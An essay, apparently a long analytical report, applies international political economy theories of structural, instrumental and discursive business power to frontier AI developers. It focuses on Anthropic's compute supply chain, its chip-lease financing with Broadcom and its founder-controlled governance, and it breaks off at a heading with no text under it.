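# Structural and Business Power Theories from International Political Economy Applied to AI Firms

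## What it means for a firm to have power over a state

International political economy (IPE) studies how political authority and markets shape each other across borders. Scholars of international relations have mostly written about the power states hold over other states, but IPE scholars gave more attention to companies. In the 1970s and 1980s, they studied how far corporations entering a country shaped its government's agenda by promising jobs and income (Fuchs and Lederer, *The Power of Business*, 2007).

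Companies count as political actors in this tradition because governments must answer for the consequences of their commercial decisions. A firm can change a minister's options by closing a plant or refusing to sell a product, without lobbying. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, faults mainstream international relations for overlooking how global capitalism turns large firms into international players. In recognition of this role, Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017, and the European Union's diplomatic service opened a Silicon Valley office in 2022, as Bosoer notes in *Between retreat and return*.

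Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, are a recent case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The wealth around them is vast. By Bosoer's figures, Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet were each worth between $2.6 trillion and $4.5 trillion in early 2026. But Fuchs and Lederer regard comparisons of size as a very rough guide to power at best, because such comparisons leave out the political process, through which money may or may not turn into influence over governments.

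### Kinds of power

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This is relational power. An AI developer uses it if it refuses to sign a contract until a ministry drops a clause on audits, and the ministry drops it.

Susan Strange, one of the founders of IPE in Britain, thought this missed most of what mattered. In *States and Markets* (1988), which Gwynn excerpts in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, Strange defined structural power as the power to decide "how things shall be done" and so to shape the arrangements within which other actors must choose. Strange traced this power to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. If all of a ministry's systems depend on one company's product, that company may get what it wants without having to persuade the ministry.

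Another body of work uses a similar term, the structural power of business, for the influence that a firm gets from its economic function, above all from governments' reliance on private investment. In the best-known account, by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, officials look after firms' profits without being asked, because they need firms to invest and hire.

Fuchs and Lederer warn against confusing the structural power of business with structural power in Strange's sense. Strange's leading example was the United States government, which cannot threaten to move its factories abroad. A carmaker that threatens to close the only large plant in a small country has a good deal of the structural power of business there, but probably none in Strange's sense, since it doesn't shape the world's rules on trade and credit. An AI developer could have either kind of power without the other.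 For example, it might set the technical conventions that a country's software follows while employing nobody and building nothing there.

In *Commanding heights?*, Fuchs divides the political power of business into instrumental, structural and discursive power. Structural power in this scheme is the business kind, the power to move money. Fuchs and Lederer widen it to include the power to set rules, which firms have when they write their own industry's rules through self-regulation or in partnership with a government.

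Instrumental power is influence through means outside the firm's core business, such as lobbying, donations and hiring officials. An AI developer uses this power when it pays lobbyists to weaken the reporting requirements in a safety bill.

Discursive power is influence over how people understand a problem and which solutions seem reasonable to them. For example, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, told governments that they must invest in "sovereign AI" because it "codifies your culture" (Srivastava and Bullock 2024, *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*). Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce, and that infrastructure needs the chips Nvidia sells. A government that accepts this framing can come to see a large purchase from an American supplier as an act of independence.

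A company can substitute one of these kinds of power for another. Fuchs and Lederer expect a company to lobby harder if it cannot credibly threaten to leave. Heavy lobbying may therefore mean that a company lacks other kinds of power, and a company that hardly lobbies may have enough power without it.

### The AI supply chain

What a company can threaten or promise depends on its position in the AI supply chain. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, count five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and applications. High fixed costs and economies of scale favour big firms in these markets. As of late 2026, Nvidia leads the design of AI chips, ahead of AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones.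 Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, put the chips in data centres and rent them out. Frontier developers use these chips and data centres, together called compute, to train and run their models. Other businesses build applications on the models. The delivery company DoorDash, for instance, uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud to answer calls from its drivers, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026).

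OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the infrastructure their models run on. The research group Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that both get almost all their compute from cloud providers, with OpenAI relying mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon. Google, by contrast, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models itself. Epoch AI presumes that Meta's AI laboratories also work mostly on Meta's own machines. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that OpenAI's own use came to 10% to 15% of the world's supply.

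AI firms that rent computing power have made very large spending commitments. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion through 2045 to compute and chip deals that it largely cannot back out of, including $121.3 billion with Google, $120.5 billion with SpaceX and $110 billion with Amazon, as The Indian Express reported from the company's prospectus in *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to buy another $100 billion of computing from Amazon over eight years. Amazon sells both firms' models to its cloud customers alongside its own, Nova and Ergo. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers could favour their own products in pricing or access to capacity, and listed its dependence on TSMC as another vulnerability, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

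Both developers are trying to reduce this dependence. OpenAI has designed a chip with Broadcom and plans to buy Google's chips, TechRadar reported in *OpenAI to purchase Google TPU chips as AI infrastructure demand surges*. This gives it more suppliers, though Google is also a direct competitor. For now, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can promise or withhold its service entirely on its own, because their cloud providers have a say, as does any government with leverage over those providers or TSMC.

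### What AI adds to the power of governments and companies

Srivastava and Bullock apply Fuchs's scheme to AI itself. They ask what AI systems offer governments and corporations in three areas of global governance: violence, markets and rights.

| Who, and in which area | Instrumental power | Structural power | Discursive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments: violence | Autonomous weapons; cyber attack and defence | Closer surveillance of the population | Propaganda tailored to the individual |
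| Governments: markets | Tax enforcement; detecting welfare fraud | Chip export controls, with AI to monitor compliance | Making private, automated public services seem normal; rallying support for domestic firms |
| Governments: rights | Gathering and analysing evidence for police and courts | AI inside official procedures, such as assigning cases to judges | Persuading citizens to trade privacy for public safety |
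| Corporations: violence | Security contractors with AI weapons or surveillance and little accountability | Predictive policing and spyware | Home cameras and apps that heighten the sense of threat |
| Corporations: markets | Selling AI tools and advice on using them | Dominance through data, compute and talent | Making AI in every product seem normal |
| Corporations: rights | Monitoring employees | Automated hiring; replacing workers | Making the loss of personal data seem inevitable |

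This catalogue by Srivastava and Bullock covers uses that exist or might come to exist, without estimating how much power any of them confers. Most of the corporate entries concern power over employees, customers, rivals or the public, and few describe power over a government. Predictive policing and spyware come closest, but the state usually buys these tools willingly and gains power from them. Srivastava and Bullock make a similar point about sovereignty when they write that governments try to assert control over private AI systems while depending on them to govern. A company can gain power without a government losing any, so a list of what AI companies can do is weak evidence of whether governments are giving way to them.

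### Telling power from shared interest

Power over a state needs a stricter test. A firm has power over a government when, because of the firm, an outcome differs from what the government would otherwise have chosen. This is Dahl's definition of power applied to a government. It also fits the definition Strange adopted in 1996, that power is the ability to affect outcomes so that one's own preferences come before those of others. The firm need not ask for anything, so the test covers both kinds of structural power as well as lobbying.

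A firm's power over a state is hard to identify because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the firm. Officials add to the difficulty by anticipating how firms will react. Fuchs and Lederer remark that the structural power of business may "not leave a trace", because a company need not voice the threat to move its investment. A minister who expects AI developers to withhold their products if a bill passes may never have the bill drafted, so there would be no meeting, letter or vote for a historian to find.

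The outcome in such a case depends on what the minister believes, so Babic, Huijzer and colleagues (2022), in *How does business power operate?*, centre their account on policymakers' perceptions. They cite the political scientist Tasha Fairfield, who argues that structural power depends on those perceptions, whatever the actual effect of disinvestment would be. A mistaken belief that a company will leave can give it as much power as a correct one, at least until someone tests the belief. Beliefs also change, sometimes quickly. In 2018 the Dutch government planned to abolish a dividend tax, which would have benefited several large multinationals, but the plan collapsed before it took effect.

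Visible victories and defeats can also mislead. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson 2002) shows why by placing policy options on a line from one side's ideal to the other's. For AI, the line might run from compulsory licences for every large model to no rules at all. Suppose that developers want no rules, and that the legislature debates only two bills, one for a voluntary code and one for a light duty to publish safety reports. It passes the second over the developers' objections. The industry has lost the vote, but both bills were near its end of the line, and what needs explaining is why the legislature never considered licences.

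A company's stated position is also unreliable evidence of what it wants. A developer that endorses a mild bill may like it, or may think it is the least bad law it can get. Hacker and Pierson found that many American employers came to accept the Social Security Act, the 1935 law that created federal old-age pensions, once they saw no prospect of repealing it. Their later attitude alone would wrongly suggest that they had wanted the law all along.

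One way to test whether business has structural power is to work out what the historical record should look like if it does, and then check. Before the 1930s, American social policy belonged mainly to the individual states, which feared losing firms to their neighbours. Reforms that suited employers spread, including workers' compensation, which 95% of the 25,000 employers in a 1910 survey favoured. Reforms that threatened to cost employers money stalled. By 1929 only six states had old-age pension laws, with roughly 1,000 recipients in the whole country. The Depression then moved the decisions to Washington, where the threat of relocating to another state counted for much less, and the Social Security Act passed despite business opposition. The Depression also changed a great deal else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that move, but it is better evidence than a match between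 what employers wanted and what they got.

A match between policy and a firm's preferences is especially weak evidence of power in the case of AI firms, because their home government often wants what they want. Bosoer observes that the United States is among the few governments not asking for more digital sovereignty, arguably because most of the big technology companies are American and largely aligned with those in power. If Washington declines to regulate OpenAI, the cause might be OpenAI's influence or officials' own conviction that the country must stay ahead of China, and the outcome alone would not show which.

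Dependence can also run in both directions. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, complains that scholars of domestic politics portray the American state as captive to business lobbies, while scholars of international politics portray it as powerful enough to pursue foreign banks across borders. Culpepper finds much truth in both views, because the American government needs its giant banks and the banks need the American market and the goodwill of its regulators. An AI developer that prevails on one issue may have made concessions on another.

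Open disputes between a firm and a state are the most informative cases, because each side has to state what it wants. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over the conditions for using advanced AI in defence work. The issues included surveillance and autonomous weapons. An observer can compare the outcome of that dispute with what the government asked for.

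## Strange's four structures and where AI developers stand in them

An open dispute, such as Anthropic's with the Department of Defense, shows which side gives way. Susan Strange was more interested in who had set the terms on which the two sides met. In *States and Markets* she looked for the answer in four structures: security, production, finance and knowledge. She never quite defined a structure. Haggart and Germain (2025), in *Strangely inspired*, take her to mean a set of institutional arrangements that determines how people normally carry out an activity and make decisions within it.

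### What each structure decides

The security structure arises wherever some people protect others. People want protection badly enough that their protectors usually gain a say in other matters, such as who gets a share of the food or who acts as judge. Strange asked who provides security to whom, against what threat, and what the protected give in return. States are the main providers today, but she asked the same questions about the Mafia and Chinese secret societies.

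The production structure determines what people make, for whom, by what method and on what terms. The finance structure determines who gets credit. In an advanced economy investors spend credit, which lenders can create as long as others have confidence in them. Whoever controls credit therefore controls which industries grow. Strange thought many Marxists had misunderstood finance because they imagined that capitalists must accumulate profits before investing.

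The knowledge structure determines what people discover, how they store it, and who may pass it on to whom. It also covers beliefs, including beliefs about right and wrong. Priests once had power over kings through this structure. In Strange's day, technology was the knowledge that governments and firms wanted most.

The oil trade shows how control of a structure changes the choices open to others. In the 1950s and 1960s, the big oil companies offered royalties to the governments of countries with oil. A government could refuse the money, but it had no other income nearly as large, so few did. The companies' hold weakened only when the producing states had learned how the oil business worked and saved enough from the royalties to challenge them. These gains in knowledge and finance gave the states more power over production.

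Strange pictured the structures as a four-sided pyramid in which each face touches the other three and none is always the base. Marxists would have put production at the base, and realist scholars of international relations would have put military force there. Her counterexample was the United States in 1948. It had the world's only atomic bombs, but to restart Europe's factories it needed food and machinery to send, dollars to lend, and a widespread belief abroad that it meant well.

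If no structure always comes first, we can't tell from the theory alone who has power in a particular case. Haggart and Germain make it a principle of Strange's approach to always investigate who exercises structural power. Strange advised finding the main bargains in a situation, including unspoken ones, and asking which might break.

### Do American firms strengthen the American state?

In the 1980s many American scholars believed that the United States was losing its leading place in the world economy. In *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony*, Strange (1987) found this belief suspiciously convenient because it excused Americans from responsibility for their effect on the international system. She concluded that the United States dominated all four structures.

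She explained the role of companies a year later, in *The future of the American empire* (1988). She argued that the usual manufacturing statistics were misleading because they counted factories inside American borders. She cared more about the share of world output that American executives directed, wherever the factories were. She called corporations the "legions" of a nonterritorial empire that extended Washington's reach. The US government could direct American companies in Japan far more easily than the Japanese government could direct Japanese companies in the United States.

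The evidence in Strange's 1987 article was flawed. She relied on a *Business Week* table that she took to show that the American share of world output in various industries had barely changed since 1970. Milner and Snyder, in *Lost hegemony?*, objected that she had misread the table, though they allowed that her argument might still be right.

By 1996, when she published *The Retreat of the State*, Strange was arguing that authority was passing from states to markets and firms. She regretted having put the state first in her earlier work, and suggested that *Markets and Authorities* would have been a more accurate title for her 1988 book. *Power and Counter-Power*, a sociological critique of her theory, quotes a 1994 essay in which she listed what states were slowly losing, including the ability to defend themselves, correct slumps, determine the value of their currencies and tax companies.

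In both accounts, an American company decides which models a foreign government can buy and on what terms. The accounts differ on the company's relationship with the US government. In the 1988 account, the US government can direct an AI developer, so the developer's power abroad is also the government's. In the 1996 account, the developer bargains with the US government too, and may win. The US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, citing security, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *Anthropic上市文件近百頁談風險* (2026). That fits the 1988 account better, though one order is weak evidence for a general claim.

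### Knowledge

Frontier developers have the most power of their own in the knowledge structure. They decide what to research, which findings to publish, and which models to sell or withhold. A customer who pays for Anthropic's Claude gets its answers but not the trained parameters that produce them.

Developers are also the first and heaviest users of their own models. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of this went to training, research and internal use of Claude. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September. A developer whose models help build their successors can use a lead in one generation to gain a lead in the next. The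 commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes this to be Anthropic's core business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Haggart and Germain split the knowledge structure into two kinds of power. Knowledge-regulation is control over the creation, spread and use of knowledge, and withholding a model is a clear example. Knowledge-legitimation is the power to decide what counts as valuable knowledge and who counts as an expert. They connect the present form of knowledge-legitimation with "dataism", the belief that a large enough dataset and skill in analysing it can substitute for training in a field such as medicine or city planning. Officials who share that belief will tend to trust a technology company over their own department's specialists, even if the company has done nothing to persuade them.

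*Power and Counter-Power* calls the knowledge structure the weakest part of Strange's theory, because the other three have obvious objects (defence, property and money) while knowledge covers beliefs, information and communication. Separating control over access from control over what counts as expertise also helps with this old complaint, by giving researchers two narrower things to look for.

Strange thought knowledge was harder to keep control of than the other three sources of power, and AI developers have found the same. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI laboratories that trained their models on Claude's answers, in which case Anthropic was selling its rivals the means to catch up. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) notes that the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek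 came close to the frontier in late 2024 and early 2025 at a fraction of Western training costs.

A developer's power over knowledge therefore fades unless it keeps training better models. It needs chips and credit to do this, and it gets most of both from other companies.

### Production

Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its supply of compute. A shortage usually strengthens the bargaining position of compute suppliers. Anthropic has tried to improve its own position by running its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) describes how Anthropic's own software distributes work among them, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier.

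However, all four designers depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, to make their chips, as UDN's *AI巨頭Anthropic上市文件點名台灣* (2026) points out, and most of the fast memory that the chips use comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business* (2026) reports that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, leaving Anthropic short of chips. Anthropic warned that a war, a blockade or an earthquake could cut supply badly, and that new factories elsewhere, including in the United States, might not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future.

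Taiwan is also where security affects Anthropic most directly. The island's safety depends on governments and their armed forces, and no AI developer can supply it. If security there broke down, Anthropic would face a shortage of chips, then a shortage of models to sell. This fits Strange's argument that the four structures affect one another.

Strange's 1988 argument about geography fits advanced chips less well. She held that the location of factories matters far less than the location of the people who decide what to produce. By that standard advanced chips are an American success, since Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google design them in the United States. But these companies could not get their chips made if the factories in Taiwan stopped, and nobody could build replacements quickly, so the location of the factories matters a good deal.

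Ereli would revise the theory further by making compute a fifth structure, or the "material substrate" on which the other four increasingly depend. Armies, factories, banks and laboratories do use AI more than they did, but Strange refused to make any structure the base of her pyramid. She classed energy and international transport as secondary structures shaped by the main four, although everything depends on them too. Compute seems to belong with them, since export controls, supplier credit and engineering skill all shape who gets it. Calling it a fifth structure would make those influences harder to see.

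### Finance

The prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, is the best available evidence on how a frontier developer pays for its compute. A confidential draft put planned spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). The public filing left the table of contractual obligations blank, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) noted. An amendment on 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion as of 30 September. That figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under arrangements with no fixed amount. Mint's count came to $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030.

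Those are very large sums even for a company growing this fast. Tom's Hardware calculated that the five biggest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic can't easily reduce this spending if growth slows. CNA reported that about 80% of the commitments in the September draft were impossible to cancel or payable whether or not Anthropic used the compute. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference. The main exception was a set of agreements with Elon Musk's xAI, most of which Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice.

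Several of the recipient companies also invested in Anthropic. The table combines figures from CNA and UA.News, the Google total that The Indian Express took from the prospectus, and the Microsoft investment reported in tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease | What the supplier may invest or lend | Develops rival models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Up to $20 billion | Yes |
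| Amazon | $110 billion | Up to $15 billion | Yes |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Up to $5 billion | Yes |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion, a five-year lease | Up to $42 billion | No |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Up to $5 billion | No |

Critics call this circular financing because a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales rise, but part of that revenue is its own money. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia said they might together invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

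The arrangements with Broadcom go furthest. Broadcom works with Google on Google's AI chips, which Anthropic is leasing. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which four financial firms, including Citi and Blackstone, fund a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover the gap between 72.5% of the amount outstanding and the equipment's sale price, up to a maximum of about $43 billion. For example, if Anthropic still owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay the lenders $14 billion and they would lose the remaining $11 billion.

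Under a separate agreement, Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9% interest to help with its lease payments. The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic's revenue falls short of agreed conditions, and the loan may then convert into Anthropic shares at 85% of their market price. Each $1 billion of debt would then buy about $1.18 billion of shares. Broadcom is thus selling the equipment, covering some of the lessor's losses, and may also lend Anthropic part of the lease payments.

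This is close to what Strange meant by power over credit. Chip companies whose finances banks trust can create purchasing power for customers who could not borrow as cheaply alone, and they can attach conditions. CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* (2026) reports that certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due at once and limit its use of the loan. Anthropic disclosed that Broadcom's two roles create potential conflicts of interest.

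Broadcom also depends on Anthropic, which CNA expects to be its largest compute customer in 2027. With tens of billions of dollars at stake, Broadcom has strong reasons to keep Anthropic in business. It is also partly responding to Nvidia, which helps finance its own customers. Anthropic was not desperate for cash, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It hoped that selling shares would give it more freedom to choose equipment and lenders. The Associated Press put the November offering at about $81 billion, less than a tenth of the commitments.

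### What money has not bought

Anthropic's voting rules largely prevent its financiers from gaining a say in what it builds, even though Strange expected advantage in one structure to carry into others. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the directors. Strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

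The founders can keep this control even after parting with most of their stock. Mint reports that each can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the time of the offering without losing a say over the founders' share, and that four of the seven can decide any ordinary issue. thezvi thinks that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that the Trust would run the company only after enough founders had left.

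Suppliers therefore cannot use votes to make Anthropic release a model early or drop a research programme. They can still affect those decisions through prices, delivery dates and loan terms. If a company owes Google a fixed sum every year, its directors may feel they have to sell more, whoever elected them. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this matters, because companies do not publish the options they rejected as unaffordable.

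### The cloud providers as rulers

The economist Cecilia Rikap would put the developers lower down. The rulers in her book *The Rulers*, reviewed in Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy*, are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which hold around 65% of the world's public cloud market. Rikap argues that their control over the production of knowledge forces almost every other firm to pay them "intellectual rents" to compete. These are, roughly, payments for access to knowledge that somebody else controls. She considers the three companies capable of controlling nearly every organisation and nation that relies on AI.

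Much of Anthropic's position fits this. The three cloud providers sell it compute, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers, and 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. On that estimate, the cloud providers' cut for reselling Claude was at most 19 cents, and probably less, because the 19 cents also covers Anthropic's own marketing.

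Anthropic's recent contracts fit Rikap's account less well. One of the largest is with SpaceX, which is not one of the three firms she names. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease chips itself and pay other firms for buildings, power and operations, so that it relies less on suppliers that are also rivals. It would still depend on Google's technology outside Google's cloud, because the Broadcom lease is for chips that Google helped to design.

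Rikap's claim is strongest for production, where the cloud providers own most of the machines and a developer would need years to build its own. It is weaker for knowledge. Amazon can stop renting servers to Anthropic, but it can't make Claude without Anthropic, and its cloud customers want Claude. We can infer little from market share about which side would concede in a dispute. The three cloud providers also depend on TSMC, so if depending on a supplier means a firm can't be dominant, they aren't dominant either.

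### The theory's critics and the 2025 revision

Strange's theory can place power with Anthropic, Amazon, Broadcom or TSMC, depending on which structure one examines, so it is open to the complaint that it explains too little. Carla Norrlöf, whose objections Haggart and Germain discuss, finds Strange's benchmarks unclear. Writing about international currencies, she argued that Strange's categories could not separate a currency's political features from its economic ones. She saw promise in the idea that advantage in one structure can help in another, but thought Strange never convincingly explained how.

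Benjamin Cohen argues that Strange's framework is poorly equipped to identify who has authority in finance because so many new actors have entered it. Informal norms now govern much of what formal rules once governed. Strange called the result "ungovernance", and Cohen prefers "leaderless diffusion".

Haggart and Germain respond by giving knowledge a privileged place and treating it as part of security, production and finance. They think control over knowledge, once one input among several, has become a source of wealth and authority in its own right. They also propose four steps for research: finding the bargains that set the rules, identifying everyone involved or excluded, assessing who has most influence and whose interests the result serves, and tracing the result's effects in the other structures.

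Their best answer to Norrlöf's question about how the structures interact is the history of intellectual property, in which each step can be checked. In the late 1980s the US government began pushing for strong patent and copyright protection in trade agreements. In 1994 it secured TRIPS, an agreement that created enforceable intellectual property rights worldwide and that countries had to accept to join the World Trade Organization. This decision about knowledge changed who controlled production, because firms with valuable patents could now lead supply chains that crossed many countries.

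Haggart and Germain offer less on benchmarks. Applying the four steps to Anthropic's chip leases does identify the relevant factors: the lease and loan agreements, the banks and Broadcom, the absence of TSMC and any government from the negotiations, and the effect on what Anthropic can afford to train. Influence is harder to assess. Investors' acceptance of shares with few or no votes might show that financiers now defer to technical experts, as the revision predicts, but it might equally show that investors will accept poor terms from any company growing this quickly. Haggart and Germain give no measure that would separate these explanations, so Norrlöf's objection still partly holds.

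On Cohen's point, Haggart and Germain offer a sketch of finance since the 2008 crisis. Governments used to negotiate the main rules in bodies such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Now, they argue, PayPal, Meta, Binance and others write the ground rules for private digital money. They thus name some of the new authorities, but only in a part of finance that they admit is still used mostly by wealthy people, early adopters, risk-takers and organised crime. They present the sketch as a roadmap for further research. They also concede much of what Cohen said by writing that authority can arise without any single body holding a preponderance of material power, but they keep Strange's conviction that the American state is the most important centre.

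Giving knowledge priority also has a drawback. Strange's pyramid had no permanent base, and the revision comes close to giving it one, although it holds that the importance of each structure will rise and fall over time. Anthropic is a hard case for the revision because it sells one of the most sought-after forms of knowledge in the world but has still had to promise hundreds of billions of dollars to companies that make and own machines.

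## How dependence on private investment constrains governments

Companies that own AI computing hardware can usually choose where to put it. A government that wants new data centres, and the growth and tax revenue that may come with them, therefore has a reason to keep those companies happy even if they never ask for favours. The political scientist Charles Lindblom's book *Politics and Markets* and the sociologist Fred Block's essay "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule", which Jacobin has reprinted, gave this argument its standard form in 1977.

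### Why nobody has to lobby

In Lindblom's account, market societies leave some public tasks to companies, which decide how many people to hire, what to produce and where to build. A minister can give orders to a tax inspector but has to induce a carmaker to open a factory by offering roads, subsidies, tax breaks or favourable laws.

Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* explains Lindblom's account of how companies gain political influence. Voters punish governments for unemployment, inflation and stagnant living standards, which all depend heavily on companies' decisions. Any official who understands the job will therefore give companies much of what they need. Such an official, Lindblom wrote, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so". He called the result the privileged position of business.

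Block added that the state's own finances also depend on private investment. When business slows, tax receipts fall and borrowing gets harder, so officials lose both public support and the means to pay for their programmes. This is true whatever the officials believe. Block concluded that investors collectively hold a veto over policy, because they can cause serious political trouble by investing too little. He considered lobbying and donations secondary, calling them "icing on the cake".

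Investors don't need to coordinate to use this veto. Each company forms its own view of whether the country is stable, whether taxes will rise, and whether officials will interfere. Block called the sum of these judgements business confidence. He thought it was short-sighted, since it can fall in response to reforms that would help business in the long run and can recover after a coup.

Block described how a loss of confidence might bring down a reforming government. A left-wing party wins an election after promising higher wages and better public services. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the currency. If the government presses on, companies raise prices to protect their profits, money leaves the country and foreigners become reluctant to lend. The government may then impose controls on prices, imports and the movement of money, but these alarm domestic owners, who stop investing.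 Unemployment rises and shops run short of goods. The government loses its majority or, in the worst case, the army removes it. Block based this account partly on Chile under Salvador Allende, whom the army overthrew in 1973. He accepted that people conspire against such governments but thought a loss of confidence could bring them down without a conspiracy.

A 1982 essay by Lindblom, reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers's *The Political Economy*, makes the same point about much smaller reforms. It describes an "automatic punishing recoil" from business. A manufacturer that expects new regulations might cancel a planned expansion out of ordinary prudence, and the town would lose the jobs. A union can also hurt the public by striking, but it has to organise each strike and can strike only occasionally. In Lindblom's own town, officials hesitated to act against a chemical plant whose fumes irritated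 people's eyes, because the plant might move to another state.

Neither Lindblom nor Block thought that business always wins. Lindblom noted that companies adapt to many reforms, and that legislators make others bearable with tax relief or loan guarantees. Companies also exaggerate the harm from regulation. Lindblom thought the carmaker Chrysler was almost certainly wrong to blame environmental rules for its financial trouble. Block argued that the veto fails in major wars, when military orders replace private investment, and in deep depressions, when investors have little left to withhold. In 1933 President Roosevelt took the United States off the gold standard, which would normally have driven capital abroad, but investors saw no safer country to send it to. The veto therefore depends on investors having a better place to put their money.

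Tesla's factory in the German state of Brandenburg shows how dependence on private investment can constrain a government. Blokland reports that it opened in March 2022 with plans to employ 12,000 people, in a state with 1.1 million workers. To get it, officials had to change zoning plans, clear a 300-hectare forest, build access roads and move a railway station by two kilometres. However, although the government badly wanted the factory, it did not suspend the law for Tesla. The state still went through environmental reviews and residents' objections, so Tesla had only provisional permits at the start of 2022 and began production months late.

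### Expected taxes and taxes already in force

*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein 1988) uses a formal model to test whether companies' pursuit of profit prevents a government from taking much from their owners without losing investment. In the model, a government with the right taxes and transfers can divide consumption between owners and wage earners in almost any proportion without reducing investment. But a policy that does not reduce investment once it is in force can still reduce it while owners are waiting for the policy to take effect.

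The first result depends on taxing only the profits that owners take out and spend. Reinvested profits are not taxed, so the tax does not change how attractive investing is relative to spending.

A two-period example, much simpler than Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, shows why the timing matters. An owner has 100 and invests an amount I. She spends the rest now, after paying tax at rate t1. Next period she gets I back, with no return on top, and spends it after paying tax at rate t2. She cares equally about both periods, and her satisfaction in each is the square root of what she spends. She therefore chooses I to maximise:

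√((1 − t1)(100 − I)) + √((1 − t2)I)

The best choice satisfies:

I / (100 − I) = (1 − t2) / (1 − t1)

| Tax now | Tax next period | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 |
| None | 50% | 33 |
| 50% | None | 67 |

A constant tax takes the same share of her spending in both periods, so she gains nothing by moving money from one to the other. She invests 50, and the government collects 25 in each period. If she expects a new 50% tax next period, she spends more now, while spending is untaxed, and invests only 33. The government then collects about 17. If the tax had come as a surprise, she would have invested 50 and the government would have collected 25.

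The exemption for reinvested money matters a great deal. If the government took half of her 100 before she decided how much to invest, and taxed nothing later, she would have 50 left and would invest only 25.

The effect of an expected tax also depends on the assumption that her satisfaction is the square root of what she spends. If it were the logarithm instead, she would invest 50 in all four cases. The expected tax makes saving less rewarding, but it also gives her more reason to save, because she will be poorer next period. With a logarithm, these two effects cancel exactly. An owner who cared even more about steady spending would invest more when she expected a tax. So whether an expected tax deters investment, and by how much, depends on how real owners behave.

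Przeworski and Wallerstein's second result is a problem for democracies because parties campaign on their tax plans and parliaments debate them for months, so owners nearly always have warning. A government could avoid the problem by changing taxes without warning, but owners who had been surprised once would probably expect another surprise.

### Testing the theory

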